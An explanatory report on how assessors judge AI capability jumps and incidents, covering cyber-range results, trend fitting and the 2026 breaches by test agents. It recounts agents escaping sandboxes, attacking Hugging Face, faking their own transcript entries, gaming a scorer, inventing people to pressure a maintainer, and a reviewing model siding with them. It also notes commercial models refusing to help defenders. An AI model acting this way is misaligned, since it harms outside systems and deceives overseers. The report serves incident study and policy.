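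The model failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure was weak evidence of whether it could attack such equipment.

In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that Anthropic's partners also had this version. So a team that tests one version and publishes the results under the product's name can understate the capabilities customers already have.

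AISI could now also compare the model with its trend estimates. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out well above the trends with doubling times of eight months and 4.7 months. It is hard to say how far above, because the test was too easy for them. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and none would take longer than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always solved five and solved the sixth when AISI removed the cap. Without failures on long tasks, AISI could not tell at what task length the models' reliability would start to drop.

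AISI later ranked the two models' gains among the largest it had seen since it began testing in 2023. It did not say whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off.

### Was the alarm overdone?

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI's early comparison also found the two models at a similar level, and that AISI saw cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvement.

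In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

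Epoch AI found two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so even a much better model could score only slightly higher. The gap was clear on harder benchmarks released later, such as ExploitBench.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence because few people had access to Mythos Preview, and the public versions of leading American models have safeguards switched on.

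The sceptics had a stronger case about finding flaws than about exploiting them. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could more searching. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to its partners for this kind of search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if people had used them as intensively. The security startup AISLE said that even small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

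Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and reported four false positives. curl's lead developer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier tools. This was a hard test, though, because other AI tools had already scanned curl and may have left very little to find.

The size of a jump also depends on cost. The security company XBOW, whose tests The Decoder describes, found that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But XBOW also found that an agent running on GPT-5.5 often did as well or better for less money if it had more time, so the jump was smaller for an attacker on a budget than the benchmarks suggest.

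Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws. Its advantage in finding them was probably mostly that it raised fewer false positives and better judged which flaws were serious. That seems right, although much of the seven-month lead comes from four tests, one of them Anthropic's own. Even at the low end of the interval, the model was three months ahead.

The review appeared nine weeks after the announcement and used benchmarks that had not been available in April, so nobody could have produced it in the first week. AISI's quick finding still held up, largely because AISI claimed only that the model was a step up and could attack weakly defended networks.

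### One outlier or a faster trend

A single model above the trend line may be an exception or the first point on a steeper line. A minister deciding whether hospitals should patch this week hardly needs to know which, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting how soon the next such model will arrive.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows one way to test for a change of trend. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and ones that bend upwards, and checked which best predicted results it had held back. The held-back results are important because curves that can bend always fit the data they were fitted to at least as well as straight lines do. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. In a separate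 analysis, it dated the change on its general index to April 2024, when the rate of progress nearly doubled.

A lab can also speed up without moving the frontier's trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, separated the index by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then but showed a similar acceleration in late 2025. On this reading, each company roughly doubled its pace once, perhaps for the same reason, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice. The data for a single company are sparse, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

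Todd looked for signs outside the benchmarks, including AI companies' revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. These are useful because developers can't train a model to score well on them, but they are slow and ambiguous. For example, revenue growth was accelerating because of Anthropic, but might return to the industry's usual rate once Anthropic caught up with OpenAI.

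### METR's reading of OpenAI's training record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average, over a sample of text, of

−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next),

so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of training.

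Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) for METR. They plotted the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 and fitted a line with one bend. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The "seven" is less certain than it looks, because there were few models after the bend and the date of the bend came from the same data as the slopes. A range would have been a better headline from the start. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's later range as four to ten times, depending on how the line is fitted.

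A break in loss is not necessarily a jump in capability. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in its own combined index. One reason is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026) gives an example from OpenAI in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so an assessor who watched only the loss would have missed the gain.

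On 5 December METR's researchers hypothesized a further reason: models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes.

The apparent break has several more ordinary explanations:

- **A backlog.** gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of improvements at once. The models would really have improved, but the new pace would not last.
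- **A change of units.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later fall look steeper by comparison.
- **Different training data.** Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, refused to use loss on a fixed sample to compare models trained on different data. A company that adds more code to its training data will get better at predicting code, whatever happens to its models' other abilities.

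gw's explanation is the hardest to dismiss, and gw faults METR for leaving it out. According to Techkoll, METR later observed that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits a backlog at OpenAI, with perhaps some general acceleration on top. The next few models should help to settle it, since a backlog runs out.

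METR's analysis is still a good example of quick work. METR published it within two days, using data that anyone could replot, and it drew specific objections within days.

### Other explanations for an apparent jump

When a new model scores far above the trend line, something other than the model may have changed. Most of these possible changes can be checked in anywhere from a few hours to two days.

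| Explanation | Quick check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per run | Rerun the new model with the older models' token limit | Its lead shrinks |
| Better agent software | Run the previous best model with the new software | The older model's score rises too |
| A changed test | Compare the models on only the tasks that stayed the same | The lead appears only on new or altered tasks |
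| A missed intermediate model | List the strong models released since the last one tested, and run one | It falls between the two, near the trend line |
| One developer catching up | Compare with the best model from any developer | The model is far above its maker's earlier ones but not above the frontier |

A larger token budget can make a model's capability appear to jump. In AISI's experiment with token budgets, a larger budget alone lengthened one model's time horizon about sixfold. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, that gain would look like a year of progress. Mythos Preview solved the longest tasks within the old token limit, so a larger budget does not explain its result. Equal token limits do not mean equal cost, however. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expected to charge up to five times as much for Mythos Preview as for an Opus model.

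A test can change while keeping the same name. AISI keeps 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks as a fixed set for comparing new models with older ones. OpenAI rebuilt a hacking test between its o3 and GPT-5 models, so Epoch AI treated the old and new versions as separate benchmarks. Combining them into one trend line could have created a false jump or hidden a real one.

A gap in testing makes ordinary progress look like a jump. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold in six months, so an organization that has tested nothing in that time should expect a large rise. The gap may also be due to an intermediate model that the developer never released. Outsiders can't test that model, but they can ask the developer whether there were earlier versions and how those scored.

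In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. An open-weight model that closed the gap completely would be a serious concern for defenders even though it would not raise the frontier, because they use those months to prepare for attackers who have the same capabilities and no safeguards to get around.

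A rise can have several causes at once. Suppose a new model, released two months after the last, has three times its time horizon, but the older model's horizon grows by half when testers give it the same new agent software. With the same software, the new model's horizon is then twice the older one's. That is 4.7 months of progress at the trend rate, which puts the new model 2.7 months ahead of the trend instead of 5.4.

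## Assessing an incident in its first days

Assessors can't repeat an incident the way they can repeat a spoiled test run on a new model. People may still be losing data or money while the assessors work, and evidence can vanish within hours as machines restart and delete old logs. The assessors also have to find out what happened before they can say what it implies about the model.

### The order of work

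Staff should stop the harm first, without waiting to understand it. They should end the run, disconnect the affected machines and cancel any passwords or access keys the AI system may have obtained.

They should then preserve the logs, the contents of the machines' storage, and the exact version of the model with its instructions, tools and settings. Cleaning up can destroy this evidence, so staff should disconnect a compromised machine immediately but copy it before they wipe it.

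The next step is to build a timeline. Every entry needs a time and a source, and the timeline should show both when things happened and when people noticed them. Claims about causes belong in a separate column. For example, it is a fact that the agent sent a file to a stranger if the network log shows it, but it is an inference that the agent believed the stranger was fictional, even if the agent wrote exactly that, because a model's stated reasons can be wrong.

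The assessors also need to ask whether the same thing could happen with another model, in another test or at another company. They should ask this before the timeline is finished, since somebody else may be using the same faulty setup that day.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of the company's systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, had caught the intrusion. Hugging Face had closed the way in, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible.

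Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because the attacker's commands looked like a request to carry out an attack. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. The company advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents attacking the company's internal systems during a cyber test called ExploitGym. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

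OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal store of software packages. The responders took the store offline, saved its contents and blocked the flaws they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day through a different flaw, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

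The responders on 5 July handled the immediate damage well. Their mistake was to fix particular flaws without asking whether the agents would look for others. OpenAI says its incident leaders did not yet understand why the agents' messages to each other mattered.

OpenAI took another nine days after 20 July to shut everything down. It blocked ExploitGym at once. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model, an internal research prototype. On 29 July they shut down another version that they had overlooked. If a company reports on the third day that a model is off, an assessor should ask how the company searched for copies.

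By the time of its August report, OpenAI had removed the package store from its research environment and required stronger isolation for work there. ExploitGym was still turned off. The company also planned closer monitoring and more centralised incident response.

### The incident in AISI's own tests

A week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI discovered an incident of its own, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

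The response was quick, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as was common in such tests, but there was no live monitoring of the runs.

AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept its code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

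Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, which weakens the comparison. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

AISI published its account in early August. OpenAI (2026) says it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the discovery. AISI needed some of that time to review the runs, but a developer told on the first day could have started searching its own records for similar behaviour.

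In its report, UK AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that the agent can solve each task in the intended way. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and on 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

### Whether it has happened elsewhere

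AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reported in late September that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The problem was therefore not confined to Mythos 5 or to one badly designed test.

A search of old records can miss cases. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic (2026) later reported that the scan had left out some transcripts in which models had internet access, and that these included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A company that first reports "we found three cases" should therefore say which records it searched and how it chose them.

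The common factor may also be a supplier. All four Anthropic incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. OpenAI had a similar problem with the testing company Irregular, whose test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the name of a fictional target unintentionally matched a real internet domain. Irregular reported related incidents at other labs that had used the same environment. An assessor who hears about one such case should ask the supplier that day for a list of its other customers.

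Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed them by 31 August. A pause like this prevents a repeat but also delays learning about new models, so it needs a condition for ending.

### Legal deadlines for reporting

California, New York and the European Union have each set time limits for developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed limits for companies that sign it.

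| Rule | Trigger | Time limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
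| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Both states | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
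| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

The Code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Signatories update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

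The triggers leave large gaps. The California State Assembly's summary of SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less damage than that. Some agents faked entries in their own records, which might have counted as deceiving the developer, but they appear to have been trying to fool an automatic scorer. The EU's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches fits the case better, though it is less clear how far EU rules cover a model that a company never put on the market.

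These duties also fall on developers, so they would not have required Hugging Face, the victim, or AISI, the tester, to file a report. But California lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, according to Counsel Stack's text of the law.

A time limit that runs from discovery also starts late if staff don't recognise what they have found. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably involved in the breach, but responders had first traced unusual activity to the same test on 27 June. An oversight body should ask for the dates of both the first alert and the discovery.

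### What to expect by each deadline

The Hugging Face case gives a rough idea of how much a developer can know by each deadline. The table counts from 20 July.

| Time elapsed | What OpenAI or its reviewers had established or done |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Its models had carried out the break-in during a cyber test, and it had named one of them |
| 72 hours | Staff had reported the shutdown of work involving the main model's family |
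| 5 days | It had stopped all training and use of the main model |
| 15 days | The agents had also used four accounts on other services, and an outside review was under way |
| 37 days | Outside reviewers had estimated the number of agents and revised the likely motive |

On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had published the exact date of the attack. So even a well-resourced developer may have only an incomplete timeline to share after three or four days.

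An oversight body can reasonably expect to learn from a 24-hour report who is affected, which system was involved and whether the harm has stopped. After 72 hours it should also expect a rough timeline and confirmation that someone has secured the evidence. At 15 days it can ask for a list of everyone affected and the results of a first search for similar cases. It should not expect a reliable finding on the cause at any of these points.

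California's law requires little more than this. A report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York will let developers amend a report as they learn more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so an incomplete timeline doesn't justify missing the deadline.

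### Facts first, as in aviation

Air accident investigators separate facts from causes in a similar way. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the country leading an investigation issues a preliminary report within 30 days of a serious accident and aims to publish the final report, including the causes, within a year. Investigators can recommend urgent safety measures at any point.

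An Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. Thirty days later, India's investigators reported that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to the cut-off position just after take-off. They added that one pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other had replied that he hadn't. They did not say who or what had moved the switches. Leaving out the cause didn't stop commentators from speculating about the pilots, but it meant the investigators had published no conclusion that they might later have to retract.

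Anthropic had to retract an early assessment of its incidents. In its 30 July disclosure, the company described them as closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

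To test whether Mythos 5 had acted on a belief that the internet was not real, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original record and added clearer signs that it was. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Still, the incidents would not have happened without the mistaken connection to the internet. A first report could have stated this and listed the model's belief as one possible explanation.

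OpenAI's account of the motive changed too. On 21 July it said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the incentive to tamper with the scoring.

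AI investigators also have less trustworthy records than air crash investigators. Engineers build flight recorders to survive a crash, and an aircraft cannot rewrite the data on its recorder. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agent transcripts they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they noticed were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's transcript with network logs stored where the agent could not reach them.

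### When the investigator caused the incident

In aviation, the airline and the manufacturer supply experts and data, but an independent agency writes the report. OpenAI and AISI each investigated itself first. They had the logs and could start immediately, but they had an interest in the answer. A developer may prefer to blame the test setup, while a testing body may prefer to emphasise the model's danger. AISI resisted that temptation fairly well, acknowledging that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved and had given the agents faulty instructions in some runs.

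On 29 July, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, it agreed terms for an outside review with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They published their findings on 26 August.

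OpenAI chose the dates the review would cover and agreed on seven questions with the reviewers. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded the agents' use of message boards in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week but provides little evidence on whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

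OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The reviewers had secured the right to describe the terms of their work, and they included a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. Outside reviewers should ask to include a similar statement, since readers can't judge the effect of redactions they don't know about.

The reviewers could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. This was a sensible way to stop the harm, but it meant the reviewers could not test how the model would behave under slightly different conditions. A developer could instead keep one working copy on an isolated machine for investigators.

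The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens each, so the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and siding with the agents too readily, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. A second team using an unrelated model would have been a useful check.

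They did find a quick way to test whether their records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts OpenAI had supplied for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message activity. A sample of 100 can be informative because, if 5 per cent of messages had no matching transcript, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be only 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰).

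Anthropic agreed to a longer review of its incidents. METR has at least eight weeks and can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These are better terms than a few days with selected records. However, AISI also said it intended to have METR review its own case, so three organisations were relying on the same small nonprofit. METR also works with AISI and has run pilot projects with both developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

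METR acknowledges that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations to establish basic facts sooner. An outside team could begin one of these within a day or two if it had already agreed terms with the developer. The team would take its own copy of the logs, confirm that no copy of the model was still running, and check a random sample of the timeline against the original records. An oversight body that has caused an incident could ask its counterpart in another country to investigate in the same way.

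## Reaching a judgment from incomplete evidence

By the fourth or fifth day, the assessors have some test results, a comparison with older models and perhaps the timeline of an incident. This evidence rarely settles the question, but somebody still has to turn it into a probability that a minister can use. The people doing this are usually tired, short of time and already leaning towards an answer.

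### What time pressure does to judgment

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They studied three habits: judging a person by the first things one hears about them, relying on ethnic stereotypes, and sticking close to an initial number when estimating a quantity. They thought all three came from one process, which they called freezing, in which a person settles on an answer and then becomes less aware of other explanations and of evidence that doesn't fit.

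The experimenters varied how rushed people were and how much they feared having their judgment evaluated. They predicted that time pressure would strengthen the three habits and fear of evaluation would weaken them. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reports three further experiments on first impressions, which strongly confirmed the predictions and agreed with the 1983 findings.

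Psychologists now explain these results by a need for closure, a desire for a definite answer. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996) divides this need into "seizing" an answer early and "freezing" on it afterwards. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) reports two studies and attributes the effect of time limits on how negotiators handled information to this need. Fatigue has a similar effect. *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* reports that students who had just sat a long final examination relied more on first impressions than rested students did. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the students accountable for their judgments.

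*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 58 medical students diagnosed 12 written cases as if they were in a busy emergency room. Some cases contained a striking but misleading clue, such as a history of prostate cancer in a patient who actually had cirrhosis of the liver. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.27 without the clue, 0.17 when the clue came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the start. With an early clue, the students also spent about 11 per cent less time on each word, apparently because they had settled on an answer and skimmed the rest.

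The experiment doesn't show what hurrying did, because the researchers told all the students to work quickly. The gap between early and late clues was also too small to rule out chance. But the shorter reading time is a warning for anyone who first learns of a new AI model from a headline about a record score.

### Experts and teams

Most of these people were students, and the evidence on experts is mixed. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* (Mason, Locke and colleagues, 2020) reviewed three experiments that compared hurried and unhurried doctors diagnosing written cases. In one, with 42 doctors, those who believed they were falling behind were less accurate. In the other two, with about 200 doctors each, hurrying made no significant difference.

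Knowledge may explain why some doctors can work quickly and safely. Al Essa and colleagues cite earlier work in which misleading clues did not harm the diagnoses of physicians who knew the findings that separate similar diseases. An AI tester who has read hundreds of transcripts may likewise spot a broken tool at a glance, but nobody has seen enough capability jumps to recognise one that quickly.

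Hurry seems to do more harm when people have to look things up, as they mostly do when assessing a new model. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions unaided and then again with a tool for searching the medical literature. The tool raised their score from 36 to 65 per cent under low time pressure, but only from 31 to 41 per cent under high time pressure.

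Teams must also pool what their members know. In *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), groups of three chose between two imaginary cholesterol drugs. The researchers split the facts favouring the better drug among the members, so no one could identify it alone. Groups with more time chose correctly more often. Groups also did better if each member kept a sheet showing which facts the others lacked.

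*Information sharing as strategic behaviour* (2016) interprets earlier research as showing that time pressure lowers the quality of decisions in both real teams and laboratory groups. However, Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, recalls that Kelly and Karau unexpectedly found that hurried groups solved hidden profile problems better than groups with ample time. An assessment team should still expect some harm from time pressure, particularly when its cyber testers, transcript readers and intelligence staff each hold a different part of the evidence.

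### A procedure that fits in one day

The schedule below is designed to address those weaknesses. It is a short version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to collect expert opinion in rounds.

1. **09:00.** The chair gives each member the question and the evidence, in a different order for each person, and marks the facts that only one member knew.
2. **10:00.** Without talking, each member writes down a probability, the assumption it depends on most, and every other explanation of the evidence that seems possible.
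3. **10:30.** The chair reads out the estimates, merges the lists of explanations and sends people to run any quick check that could rule one out.
4. **13:00.** The members discuss the evidence, beginning with the facts that only one of them had. Those with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, and the most senior person speaks last.
5. **15:30.** The members read the results of the checks and privately write a second estimate.
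6. **16:00.** The chair combines the estimates and records the range and the reasons at each end of it.

Suppose three members privately estimate the probability that a new model represents a real jump in hacking capability, and they answer 20, 40 and 70 per cent. The member at 70 has assumed that the model's one completed attack was genuine. The member at 20 has assumed that the model got a larger budget than its predecessors. They disagree about two facts that someone can look up within a few hours. If they had started by talking, they might have spent those hours arguing about how alarming the model was.

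The discussion is still worth having, because in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with thousands of volunteers, people who worked in teams made more accurate forecasts than people who worked alone. But people can come to agree through deference as well as through learning. If the three estimates move to 35, 40 and 50 per cent and nobody can name a fact that changed their estimate, the chair should be suspicious of the narrower range and keep the original estimates on file.

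### Combining the estimates

One good way to combine probabilities is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so 20, 40 and 70 per cent become 0.25, 0.67 and 2.33. The chair multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(0.25 × 0.67 × 2.33)^(1/3) ≈ 0.73.

Odds of 0.73 convert back to a probability of 0.73 ÷ 1.73, or about 42 per cent. The ordinary average is 43 per cent, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

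The choice between the two averages matters when somebody is nearly certain. If the lowest estimate were 1 per cent instead of 20, the ordinary average would be 37 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds would give 20 per cent. The lower figure is right if that member knows something decisive, but badly wrong if the member is merely stubborn. With the geometric mean, a single estimate of zero would make the group's answer zero. The chair should therefore ask anyone who gives an estimate below 5 or above 95 per cent for their evidence before including the number.

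A large panel is unnecessary. Researchers averaged the estimates of British intelligence analysts on a test problem. Adding a second analyst and then a third each made an improvement more likely, but the researchers found no clear gain from any single addition after that.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a more formal way to weigh rival explanations, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised the method, which is supposed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Analysts list every explanation and every relevant piece of evidence, then rate how well each piece fits each explanation, from +2 (fits very well) to −2 (conflicts strongly).

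Here is a small example for a model that has finished a cyber range no earlier model could finish.

| Evidence | Real jump | Leaked answers | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finished the range | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| It also finished an unpublished range | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| It needed no more tokens than older models were allowed | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Its scores on other hacking tests barely rose | −1 | +1 | 0 |

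The analysts first remove the first row, because its evidence fits every explanation equally well. Then they add up only the negative ratings. A real jump scores −1 and each rival explanation scores −2, so the real jump ranks as most likely because it has the least evidence against it. Next, the analysts check whether changing one or two doubtful ratings would change which explanation ranks first. Finally, they report the conclusion and list future signs that would support or undermine it.

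The scoring is flawed because it discards all the supporting evidence and doesn't account for how common each explanation is. If leaked answers were ten times as common as real jumps, the totals in the table would be the same.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, had a half-day of training and used ACH, while the others worked in their own way. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 facts about him, how common each was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population.

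| Tribe | Share of the population | Correct probability, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The 12 facts favour Acanda and Conda about equally. Only the population shares make Conda far more likely. Of the analysts using ACH, 12 per cent took these shares into account, compared with 52 per cent of the others. About as many analysts picked the right tribe with ACH (36 per cent) as without it (33 per cent). Guessing would have given 25 per cent.

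Analysts who used ACH were much more likely to consider which facts distinguished the tribes (80 per cent against 32) and to check how sensitive their conclusion was (60 against 4). But nine of the 25 reached a final answer that did not match their own table. The probabilities analysts gave the four tribes should also have added up to 100 per cent, which a chair can check in seconds, but the average total was 177 with ACH and 154 without it.

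Supporters of the method reply that the trial did not test ACH as designed, since only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only negative ratings. Dhami and colleagues accept that someone should test the pure method, but an oversight body will get the version that trained people use in practice. Supporters also object that real problems are messier than a puzzle about tribes. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that earlier tests had treated the evidence as perfectly accurate. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messier one. That is plausible but unproven, because a table might be most useful when there is too much evidence to keep in mind.

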